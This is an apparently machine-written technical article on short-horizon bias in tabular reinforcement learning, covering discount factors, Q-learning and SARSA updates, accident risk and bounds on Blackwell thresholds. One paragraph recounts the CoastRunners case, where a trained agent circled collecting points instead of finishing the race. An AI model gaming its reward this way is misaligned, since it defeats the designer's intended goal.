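# Short-horizon bias in tabular reinforcement learning and its effect on policy safety

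## How tabular agents learn values, and what counts as short-sighted or unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After each action, the agent observes its new situation and receives a number, the reward. The simplest agents are tabular, meaning they keep a table that estimates the reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, they correct the relevant estimate a little. Chris Watkins introduced the best-known tabular method, Q-learning, in 1989, and Rummery and Niranjan proposed the closely related SARSA a few years later. Many modern agents use a neural network instead of a table, but a table lets people check every number by hand.

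A tabular agent can pass up a larger reward for a smaller, earlier one, or take an action that causes harm many steps later. Whether it does depends heavily on how steeply it discounts future reward, how fast it updates its estimates, and how often it acts at random. The resulting policy may merely earn less than it could, or it may cause damage.

### A small decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which transition probabilities and rewards are fixed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a discounted MDP by five items: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

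Suppose a delivery cart stands at a junction in a warehouse. If it takes the action *near*, it picks up a parcel worth 2 and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends. If it takes *far*, it earns nothing and enters a corridor of two cells. In each cell it can go *on* or *stop*. Stopping ends the episode with no reward. Going on from the second cell brings the cart to a parcel worth 10 and ends the episode. The junction and the two cells are three states with two actions each, so the table has six numbers.

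The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The near parcel gives a return of 2 whatever γ is. The far parcel arrives two steps later, so it gives 10γ², which is 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1.6 at γ = 0.4. The two returns are equal at γ = √0.2, or about 0.447.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The Q-value of a state and action is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards, so it depends on the policy as well as on the warehouse. At γ = 0.9, the Q-value of *far* at the junction is 8.1 if the cart always goes on, 0 if it always stops in the first cell, and about 7.3 if it goes on with probability 0.95 in each cell. An optimal policy has the highest Q-values any policy can reach, and choosing the action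 with the largest of those values in each state gives an optimal policy.

### The two updates

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning changes one entry of the table after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The largest entry in the table for s′ is max Q(s′, ·). The target is r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted next value. Each update moves the old estimate toward the target by a fraction α of the gap between them, where α is the learning rate. The method bootstraps, meaning that its target contains another estimate. If the episode has ended, the next value is zero.

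SARSA differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, and SARSA is named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′. SARSA bootstraps from the value of a′ even when that action is exploratory, whereas Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, regardless of which one the agent takes.

One step shows how much this can matter. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the table's values are 2 for *near* and 1 for *far*, and, in the first corridor cell, 5 for *on* and 0 for *stop*. The cart takes *far*, receives no reward and arrives in that cell, where it happens to try *stop*.

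- Q-learning has the target 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the entry for *far* becomes 1 + 0.5 × (4.5 − 1) = 2.75.
- SARSA has the target 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the entry becomes 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5.

After the same experience, *far* looks better than *near* to the Q-learning agent and worse to the SARSA agent.

Both methods need to try actions that look poor, so the cart sometimes stops even when going on looks better. The common way to arrange this is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action uniformly at random. The random pick can also be the best-looking action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the best-looking one 95% of the time and the other 5%.

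### The effective horizon

An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, the scale in steps over which discounted rewards still matter. Chen and colleagues describe it as proportional to the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight. Setting γᵏ = ½ gives this half-life as k = ln 2 / (−ln γ), or roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is close to 1.

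| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 |

When γ is near 1, a small change in γ changes the effective horizon a lot. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but a reward of 100 that is 20 steps away still contributes 12.2, more than an immediate reward of 10.

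*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) makes the same point with a trained agent. The paper describes a teaching tool built on a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10, two pits end the episode with −10, and any other step gives −0.1. Q-learning with γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, found the best route to the goal because that route is worth about −0.12 from the start, while wandering forever is worth −0.2. Discounting shrinks the goal's reward to almost nothing, but there is no nearer reward to draw the agent away. At γ = 0 the agent never solved the task.

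### When short-sightedness is a bias

Whether a short horizon does any damage depends on the target horizon, which is the period over which the designer wants the policy to do well. This may be much longer than the learner's effective horizon. In principle, γ reflects how much the designer values future reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people using neural networks often lower γ to make training more stable, even when the objective has no discounting. In such cases, γ is a tuning parameter and shouldn't be taken to reflect what the designer values.

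Short-horizon bias is a learned preference for near reward that lowers performance over the target horizon. (Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, gave the same name to a different problem. Meta-learning methods, which tune an optimiser automatically, pick learning rates that are far too small when they judge them on a short stretch of training.) Whether a preference for near reward is biased therefore depends on the target horizon, which someone has to state. If the designer counts reward per episode, a cart that always takes the near parcel earns 2 instead of 10. If the cart restarts at once and the designer counts reward over 300 steps, *near*, which takes one step, earns 600 and *far*, which takes three, earns 1,000. If the near parcel is worth 4 instead, *far* is still better per episode, but *near* earns 1,200 over 300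 steps, so the same preference is correct over that horizon.

A low γ also does not prove bias. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The left branch is better over all three steps, with a total reward of 10 against 0.

| γ | Left | Right | Choice |
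|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | left |

An agent with γ = 0.1 gives almost no weight to later rewards but still takes the better branch. At γ = 0.5, the horizon is just long enough to include the reward of 50 but too short to give enough weight to the loss that follows. In a foraging task from the same paper, with 40 rewards scattered over a grid and up to 5,000 steps per episode, tabular agents did best with effective horizons of only 16 and 32 steps. Short-sightedness therefore has to be judged by the return lost over the target horizon, not by whether γ falls below a fixed number. Theory does offer one reference point, the Blackwell threshold, which is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. *On shallow planning under partial observability*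 (2024) measures shallow planning against this threshold.

### Where the bias comes from, and how to find out

An agent may keep taking the near parcel because its objective undervalues the future. At γ = 0.4, taking the near parcel is optimal under that objective, and further training will not change that.

An agent can also act short-sightedly when its objective is fine but its value estimates lag behind. If the cart uses Q-learning and starts with a table of zeros, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the first complete trip down the corridor changes only the entry for the last cell. The second trip also changes the entry for the cell before it, and the third raises the entry for *far* at the junction to about 1.0. That is still less than the nearby reward of 2, and the entry only exceeds it after the fourth trip, when it reaches about 2.5. If training stops after three trips, the agent still prefers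 the nearby reward, as it would if its discount factor were too low.

The distant outcome may also be missing from the agent's data. If the cart has never gone on from the second cell, its table does not reflect the 10, whatever the values of γ and α. The classical convergence theorems do not cover this agent, because they assume that it visits every state-action pair infinitely often, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes.

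To find the cause of a short-sighted policy, we can solve the same MDP exactly, at the same γ, and compare the two policies. The standard method is value iteration, which starts from any table and repeatedly replaces every entry at once with the reward plus γ times the expected best entry at the next state, until the values settle. Chen and colleagues show that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reaching an accuracy η takes at most (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(initial error/η) sweeps. The method uses the true probabilities and no samples, so neither the learning rate nor the exploration rate can affect the answer. If the exact solution is also short-sighted, the discount factor is the cause. If it takes the far parcel, the cause is learning or exploration. The training log usually shows whether the agent never reached the distant reward or reached it but its estimates did not yet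 reflect it.

Jueng ran this comparison on the five-by-five grid at γ = 0.95, after changing the reward for falling into a pit. With a pit reward of +5, Q-learning ended in a pit in all ten runs, although the best policy for the edited rewards still goes to the goal. By value iteration, the goal route is worth 6.38 from the start and the pit route about 4.0. The pit is only four steps away and ends the episode, and every training episode finished there, so the agent never reached the goal and could not learn its value. Jueng admits to having first thought that the agent was exploiting a badly written reward. With a pit reward of +20, the agent did the same thing for a different reason, since the best policy now goes to the pit too.

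The +20 case shows that the test needs another step. The exact solution is bad because the reward is wrong. Raising γ would not improve it, because even without discounting the pit route totals 19.7 against 9.3 for the goal. To blame the discount factor with confidence, one should solve the MDP again with the discounting suited to the target horizon and see whether the choice changes. By the same arithmetic, it would change with a pit reward of +8, which Jueng did not try. At γ = 0.95 the pit route has a slightly higher return, but at γ = 0.99 the goal route returns 8.64 against 7.47 for the pit.

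| Pit reward | Pit route, γ = 0.95 | Goal route, γ = 0.95 | Pit route, no discounting | Goal route, no discounting | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | 4.7 | 9.3 | exploration |
| +8 | 6.57 | 6.38 | 7.7 | 9.3 | discount factor |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | 19.7 | 9.3 | reward |

An exact solution requires a known MDP small enough to solve. Without one, researchers can test the learner on small artificial tasks that each isolate one weakness. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) provides a set of these. Its "discounting chain" task targets the discounting horizon, and "deep sea" targets exploration. In deep sea, the agent must move right at every one of N steps to earn a reward of 1, and each move right carries a small penalty. A random policy succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a million for N = 20. A standard neural-network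 version of Q-learning did quite well on the group of tasks that includes the discounting chain but extremely poorly on exploration, so the two weaknesses do not always occur together in practice.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a less demanding checklist: whether a random policy ever receives positive reward, whether a scripted expert can solve the task, and whether the reward arrives later than 1/(1 − γ) steps. These are sensible first checks, but the last is only a rough screen. In Jueng's grid, the agent with a two-step horizon walked eight steps to the goal. At γ = 0.95, the horizon is 20 steps and the goal is well inside it, but the agent would still choose a pit worth 8 over the goal.

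### Safety is a separate measure

So far the only loss has been reward. To speak of safety one needs to say which events must not happen, and the usual device is the error state, a state the designer wants the agent never to enter. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes it as a state that ends the agent's control with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy π from a state x as the probability of ever reaching such a state:

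ρ(x) = P( some later state, or x itself, is an error state | start in x, follow π )

There is no discount factor in this formula. An accident at step 1,000 counts as much as an accident at step 1.

A policy is safer when it has a lower probability of at least one accident over the whole deployment. If a deployment consists of n independent episodes, each with accident risk ρ, that probability is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

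The cart that always takes the near parcel is suboptimal but safe. It gives up 8 units of reward in every episode, and because its path contains no error states, it can keep doing this without hurting anyone.

We can now add a ramp at the junction. A cart that takes it has a 0.95 probability of reaching a parcel worth 12 and a 0.05 probability of tipping into a stairwell, an error state with a reward of −20. The expected return is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 20 = 10.4, which beats the corridor at every discount factor because the corridor never gives more than 10. A patient, fully trained agent that has explored everything will take the ramp, and over 100 episodes the probability that it ends up in the stairwell at least once is 99.4%. This policy is unsafe despite its high expected return, and short-horizon bias is not the cause.

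The designer could raise the penalty. Without discounting, it has to exceed 28 before the corridor has the higher return; at γ = 0.9, where the far parcel is worth only 8.1, it has to exceed 66. Geibel and Wysotzki object that this doesn't tell the designer how large the risk is. They also doubt that return and risk belong on one scale. In a chemical plant the return is the yield, and it seems wrong to them to use the same number to account for an explosion that may kill people. They treat risk as a separate quantity and look for the best return among policies whose risk stays below a chosen limit. The variance of the return would not be an adequate substitute for this risk measure, because in their grid world a policy that ran into error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that ran to the goal.

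The requirement is strict because it covers the whole deployment. To keep the probability of an accident below 1% over 1,000 episodes, the risk per episode must be about one in 100,000. Accidents caused by exploration also count if the agent keeps exploring after release. With three actions at the junction and ε = 0.1, even the cart that prefers the near parcel will try the ramp in one episode out of 30, and it has about an 81% chance of falling into the stairwell at least once over 1,000 episodes.

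## How the discount factor decides which policy is optimal

An agent can learn its MDP perfectly and still be short-sighted, because the discount factor γ is part of the objective it maximises. In small examples, algebra is enough to work out the effect of γ.

### Staying or walking

Suppose an agent stands in a cell where it earns 0.1 per step for as long as it stays. Twenty unpaid steps away there is another cell, where it would earn 1 per step forever. Nothing in this MDP is random, and the agent has one real decision to make. The two returns are:

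Staying: 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ)

Walking: γ²⁰ + γ²¹ + γ²² + … = γ²⁰/(1 − γ)

The denominators are the same, so walking wins exactly when γ²⁰ is greater than 0.1. Taking the twentieth root gives γ > 0.891.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Return from staying | Return from walking | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 0.26 | stay |
| 0.89 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | stay |
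| 0.90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.22 | walk |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.0 | 81.8 | walk |

At γ = 0.9, walking is still optimal even though the effective horizon is only half the length of the walk. By the time the agent arrives, the weight of a reward has fallen to 12%, but each reward there is ten times as large as the one the agent gave up.

For a small reward r, a large reward R and a distance of D steps, the condition becomes γ > (r/R)^(1/D). The effective horizon must therefore be at least about D/ln(R/r) + ½. This minimum grows linearly with D, and it grows without limit as r approaches R. In the table below, R = 1. The last column shows how many steps it takes, without discounting, for walking to earn more in total.

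| Small reward | Distance | Smallest sufficient γ | Effective horizon needed | Walking is ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.794 | 4.9 | 21 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 23 steps |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.966 | 29 | 41 steps |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.995 | 190 | 201 steps |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.989 | 87 | 223 steps |

Over a target horizon of 1,000 steps, an agent that stays and collects 0.1 per step earns 100, while one that walks earns 980. If the target horizon is 22 steps, staying earns 2.2 and walking earns 2, so staying is correct.

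In every row, the effective horizon needed is shorter than the time after which walking is ahead. This holds for any r, R and D in a stay-or-walk problem, because 1 − yᴰ is never more than D(1 − y) when y lies between 0 and 1. A designer who sets the effective horizon equal to the target horizon will therefore never get short-horizon bias in such a problem. However, the agent can still make the opposite mistake and walk when it should stay. With a target of 15 steps and γ = 1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.933, it walks and earns nothing within the 15 steps, when staying would have earned 1.5. Matching the two horizons is also no safeguard when rewards come only once, as with the pit worth 8 in Jueng's grid.

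### Myopic discount factors

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a more general version of this problem. In what Denis calls a distracting long-horizon MDP, the agent can indefinitely collect either a small reward in one state, which is the distraction, or a large reward in another. All other rewards are zero. The two states are as far apart as any two states in the MDP, measured by the expected number of steps on the fastest route.

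Researchers generally call γ = 0 myopic, but Denis finds no formal definition in the literature that settles whether γ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is myopic too. Denis proposes a definition based on Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor from some point γ* up to 1. Under the proposed definition, any γ below γ* is myopic, and so is any policy learned with it. In the 20-step example, γ* is 0.891, so γ = 0.89 is myopic and γ = 0.9 is not.

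Denis's definition doesn't include a target horizon, so a discount factor can be myopic by that definition and still produce the right policy for a given deployment. With a small reward of 0.9, for example, γ = 0.99 is myopic, but the resulting policy is right if the deployment lasts only 100 steps, because staying earns 90 and walking earns 80.

Denis also introduces Blackwell regret, which measures how much a learned policy loses compared with a Blackwell-optimal one:

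Blackwell regret = expected value of [ V(Blackwell-optimal policy) − V(learned policy) ]

Here V is the discounted return from the starting state, and the expectation is over possible starting states. Both returns use the larger of γ* and the discount factor used for learning, so that a short-sighted policy isn't evaluated with the same low discount factor used to learn it. Under γ = 0.85, the agent that stays is optimal and has zero ordinary regret.

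Evaluating policies at γ* itself can hide the loss from a myopic policy. Denis states that an optimal policy for a myopic discount factor always has positive Blackwell regret, but this is false in the 20-step example. γ* is the threshold at which the two policies have equal returns, so an agent that starts in the first cell and stays there has a Blackwell regret of exactly zero. At γ = 0.99, the same comparison gives a loss of 71.8. The comparison works better if the designer evaluates both policies at a discount factor clearly above γ*, or adds up their rewards over the target horizon.

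### Why two facts out of three are not enough

If a designer knows the distance, the small reward and the large reward, the formula for the 20-step example gives a sufficient γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of them is not enough. For any γ the designer picks, there is a distracting MDP that matches both known values and for which that γ is too low. The optimal policy at that γ is then not average-reward optimal, although any larger discount factor would have given a Blackwell-optimal policy.

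Suppose the designer picks γ = 0.99, which seems generous.

- If the rewards are known to be 0.1 and 1, a distance of 230 steps is enough to make the agent stay.
- If the distance is known to be 20 and the large reward is 1, the agent stays when the small reward is 0.82.
- If the distance is known to be 20 and the small reward is 0.1, the agent stays when the large reward is 0.12.

In the last two cases, the agent gives up less than a fifth of the reward per step it could have had, and the "small" reward is no longer very small. When the distance is unknown, the agent gives up nine tenths. The distance is also the hardest of the three to learn without first making the trip.

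Denis suggests that an agent could first learn the three quantities and then choose γ, but leaves this to future work. The first phase would need enough exploration to find the large reward, which a myopic agent has no incentive to seek.

Choosing γ at random does not help much either. With rewards of 0.1 and 1, the chance that a uniform draw between 0 and 1 gives a high enough γ is 11% for a distance of 20 steps, 1.1% for 200 and about 0.1% for 2,000. Denis takes this as evidence that the choice becomes arbitrarily hard, but part of the difficulty comes from drawing γ uniformly. Someone who starts with an effective horizon of 10 steps and keeps doubling it needs only eight attempts to pass the 869 steps that the 2,000-step walk requires. Knowing when to stop is harder, because the first seven attempts all give the same policy and do not show that the eighth will differ.

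Denis also applies the idea to CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI attributed this to a faulty reward function. Denis argues that a myopic γ could also explain it. That explanation holds only if finishing is worth more in the long run than circling, and Denis gives no figures for either. If circling earns more even without discounting, a higher γ would not change the boat's behaviour.

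### Nearly tied values

A discount factor just above the threshold makes the right policy optimal, but only by a small margin. In the 20-step example, the value of walking exceeds that of staying by (γ²⁰ − 0.1)/(1 − γ), which is 0.016 at γ = 0.892, 0.037 at γ = 0.893 and 0.22 at γ = 0.9. Many learning algorithms guarantee that the final policy's value is within η of the best. If η is 0.05 and γ is 0.893, the policy that always stays meets this guarantee, even though its long-run reward per step is a tenth of the best possible.

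Denis proves in general that for every η above zero, there is a distracting MDP in which a policy that is not average-reward optimal has a value within η of the Blackwell-optimal policy's at the threshold γ*. In the paper's terms, a pivot state is one where the two policies differ and their values converge as γ approaches γ*. Someone who searches for γ* by raising γ in small steps will find the policies hardest to tell apart just where the optimal policy changes.

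A Q-learning agent has an even smaller margin for error, since its table compares single actions and not whole policies. At γ = 0.9 the optimal Q-value of walking is 1.216. The optimal Q-value of staying is the value of staying for one step and then walking, which is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.216 = 1.194. The difference is 0.022, a tenth of the difference between staying forever and walking. Errors of 0.011 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the choice. Earlier work used this difference, called the action gap, to measure how hard a problem is to learn. Denis objects that it measures the value lost in a single lapse, and proposes the policy gap, which is the smallest difference in value between a policy and any other policy that acts differently in a given state. The policy gap is a better measure of how much the choice of policy matters, but an agent with a Q-table still has to get the smaller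 difference right.

Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, a variant that collects a batch of samples before it changes a Q-table entry and skips changes that are too small. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the result is within η of optimal. In the test MDP, the agent can stay for a small reward or try to move to the state with the large one, and each attempt may fail. Denis ran the algorithm five times in each of two settings, both allowing a 0.1 probability that the result is not within η of optimal.

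| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.84724541 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy η | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Mean samples until convergence | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Mean policy gap | 0.00046 | 0.0025 |
| Policy learned | stay, in all five runs | Blackwell optimal, in all five runs |

Denis reads the first column as a case where the discount factor is high enough and the guarantee holds, yet every run ends with a policy that is not even average-reward optimal. The experiment illustrates that possibility, but it cannot show what caused the difference between the columns, because γ and η changed together. In both columns, η was also far larger than the policy gap, so either policy satisfied the guarantee, and the guarantee does not explain why the second column produced the right one.

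The paper's numbers also conflict. If each attempt to move succeeds with probability p, trying to move is better than staying when γ is above r/(r + p(R − r)). The printed values of r = 0.1, R = 1 and p = 1/500 put this threshold at 0.982, above both discount factors, so staying would have been optimal in all ten runs. With r = 0.01 the threshold is 0.8347, which fits Denis's statement that 0.85 lies about 0.0153 above it, but not the statement that the first discount factor lies within 10⁻¹⁰ of it. The proof does not depend on these runs, and the 20-step example shows the same effect with numbers that anyone can check.

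### Raising the discount factor can make the choice worse

In the stay-or-walk problem, the optimal policy switches once, from staying to walking, as γ rises. In other problems it can switch more than once, so a higher γ does not always make the policy more far-sighted. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a small example. The agent chooses once among three actions, and each action leads along a fixed path to a state where the reward is zero forever.

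- Action 1 pays 1 immediately.
- Action 2 pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8, so its return is 6γ − 8γ².
- Action 3 pays nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9, so its return is (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

| γ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | action 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | actions 1 and 2 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | action 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | actions 1 and 2 |
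| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | actions 1 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | action 1 |

The best action changes from 1 to 2 at γ = 1/4 and back to 1 at γ = 1/2. It does not change at γ = 3/4, where the return of action 3 rises to 1, equal to that of action 1, and then falls. Without discounting, the total rewards for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −2 and 8/9. A designer who cares about total reward therefore loses 3 units by raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4. The fork from the first section, where a loss of 50 follows a gain of 50, has the same structure.

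Action 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upwards. But action 3 is also optimal at exactly γ = 3/4, so solving the MDP there may return action 3 instead. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which *every* optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, so here it is 3/4, not 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier papers often confused the two numbers. They also say that action 3 is not average-reward optimal, which is incorrect for this example because all three actions lead to a state with zero reward and so have an average reward of zero.

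Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, in an MDP with only two policies, the optimal policy can switch back and forth any even number of times, at any chosen discount factors. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other leads through a chain of states whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial in γ, chosen to equal 1 at each desired switching point. For switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards along the chain are about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. Between 0.2 and 0.8, however, the two returns never differ by more than 0.0042, so choosing the wrong policy loses very little discounted return. The theorem does not establish how often repeated switching matters in practice.

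As γ varies, the preference between two policies can switch at most as many times as the step-by-step difference in their expected rewards changes sign. This follows from Descartes' rule of signs. Walking minus staying gives −0.1 for twenty steps and +0.9 from then on, so there is one sign change and at most one switch. Action 2 minus action 1 gives −1, 6 and −8, which allows two. When an early loss is followed by a lasting gain, raising γ can only move the choice in one direction. When another loss follows the gain, as with delayed harm, the choice can switch back, so the designer has to check more than one value of γ.

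### Why every finite MDP has a threshold below 1

David Blackwell showed in 1962 that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy stays optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Smallwood added in 1966 that the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout (recounted in Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*). Grand-Clément and Petrik use the same argument to prove that the Blackwell threshold exists.

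For a fixed policy with transition matrix P and expected reward vector r, the vector of state values v satisfies v = r + γPv, because the value of a state is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This linear system has the solution v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule, each entry of v is a ratio of two determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so the value of each state is a rational function of γ.

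The difference between two policies' values in a state is then also a rational function of γ. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points, since a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. In the 20-step example, the difference is (γ²⁰ − 0.1)/(1 − γ), and its only zero between 0 and 1 is at 0.891. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so the differences that aren't always zero have finitely many zeros in total, and one of those zeros is the largest below 1. Between that zero and 1, the ranking of the policies in each state doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal for one γ in this range is optimal for all of them.

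Any γ above the threshold therefore gives a Blackwell-optimal policy, and every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-reward optimal. An average-reward optimal policy may not be Blackwell-optimal, because the average doesn't depend on rewards from a finite number of steps, such as the choice between 1 and −2 in the three-action example.

No single γ below 1 works for all MDPs. In the 20-step example, the threshold approaches 1 as the small reward approaches the large one, so any fixed γ below 1 fails for some pair of rewards. To keep the threshold bounded below 1, one has to restrict how finely rewards and probabilities can vary.

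### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

The available bounds assume that all rewards and probabilities are rational. Below, n is the number of states, W is the largest absolute reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers, and M is a common denominator of the transition probabilities, so M = 1 in a deterministic MDP. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b of a items.

Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first such bound for general MDPs stated directly for this threshold. Their starting point is a polynomial with integer coefficients that has both the threshold and 1 among its roots. A theorem of Rump from 1979 says how close two different roots of such a polynomial can be. In their version the rewards and probabilities share a denominator m, and q is the largest absolute numerator among the rewards. The result covers deterministic and stochastic MDPs alike:

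1 − γ* > 1 / [ 2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N ], where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · q · m²ⁿ · 4ⁿ

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, improved this considerably by finding smaller coefficients for the polynomials and using theorems that bound only a root's distance from 1, not its distance from every other root. Their results hold for two-player turn-based games, which include MDPs as the one-player case.

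Deterministic: 1 − γ* ≥ 1 / [ 24W · C(2n, n) ]

Stochastic: 1 − γ* ≥ 2^(k − 2) / [ nW (2M)^(2n − 1) · C(2n − 1, k) ], where k is 2n/3 rounded down

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, tightened the bounds again. Earlier proofs compared every policy with every other. The new proof only compares policies that differ in a single state, which is enough because a policy that no such change can improve is already optimal. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials, from 2n − 1 to n − 1. Allamigeon and colleagues state their results for the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ, and 1 divided by this rate is the effective horizon minus one. In terms of the effective horizon at the threshold, the general bound is:

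1/(1 − γ*) ≤ 1 + 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, k), where k is (n + 1)/2 rounded down

For stochastic MDPs, this bound is close to the best possible. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an MDP whose effective horizon at the threshold is more than (2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹, so the power of M cannot be lowered. The agent can either wait, with reward 0, or make an attempt, with reward −(2W − 1). To succeed, it has to advance n − 1 times in a row, each time with probability 1/M, and any failure sends it back to the start. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. With M = 10, W = 1 and 11 states, the agent needs ten billion attempts on average, and attempting only becomes optimal when the effective horizon is about ten billion steps. The two policies also differ in average reward, so requiring only average-reward optimality would not let the designer use a shorter effective horizon.

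The situation is better in deterministic MDPs. For average-reward optimality with n ≥ 5 states, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that an effective horizon of just over 4W · C(n + 1, 3) steps is enough, which grows only with the cube of the number of states. Blackwell optimality can require a much longer horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues show this by turning an integer polynomial into a loop of states whose rewards are its coefficients, so that the threshold is the polynomial's largest root below 1. Some polynomials have roots extremely close to 1, so some deterministic MDPs have an effective horizon at the threshold of more than W · exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. With W fixed, the best known upper bound grows like exp(c′√n log n) for a different constant c′, so a gap remains between the two bounds.

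The 2025 paper also gave bounds based on the Mahler measure, which measures a polynomial's size using its roots. Allamigeon and colleagues found that the number-theory result behind these bounds lacked a necessary condition, and gave a corrected version. The corrected version helps for some deterministic MDPs, but the general bound above is always better for stochastic ones.

The 20-step walk and the gamble with 11 states show how large these bounds are. The walk has 21 states and, after scaling, rewards of 1 and 10. Each bound is an upper limit on the effective horizon at the threshold.

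| | 20-step walk (deterministic) | Gamble (stochastic) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9.2 | 10¹⁰ |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | over 10⁶⁶² | about 10⁶⁶⁷ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹³ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, for average reward only | 6.2 × 10⁴ | – |

These bounds have improved greatly since 2023, but even the best of them is thousands of times larger than necessary for the walk. The walk is an easy MDP, and a bound for all MDPs of a given size must also hold for the worst of them.

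### Choosing a discount factor without a model

Even a very weak bound can be useful when the MDP is known. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming with exact fractions still finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, because the time depends on the number of digits in 1 − γ and not on the effective horizon. A tabular learner can't use this method because it has to learn from samples without knowing the MDP. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the number of samples that some model-free methods need grows with the cube of the effective horizon. Double-precision arithmetic would also round the 2023 value for the walk to exactly 1.

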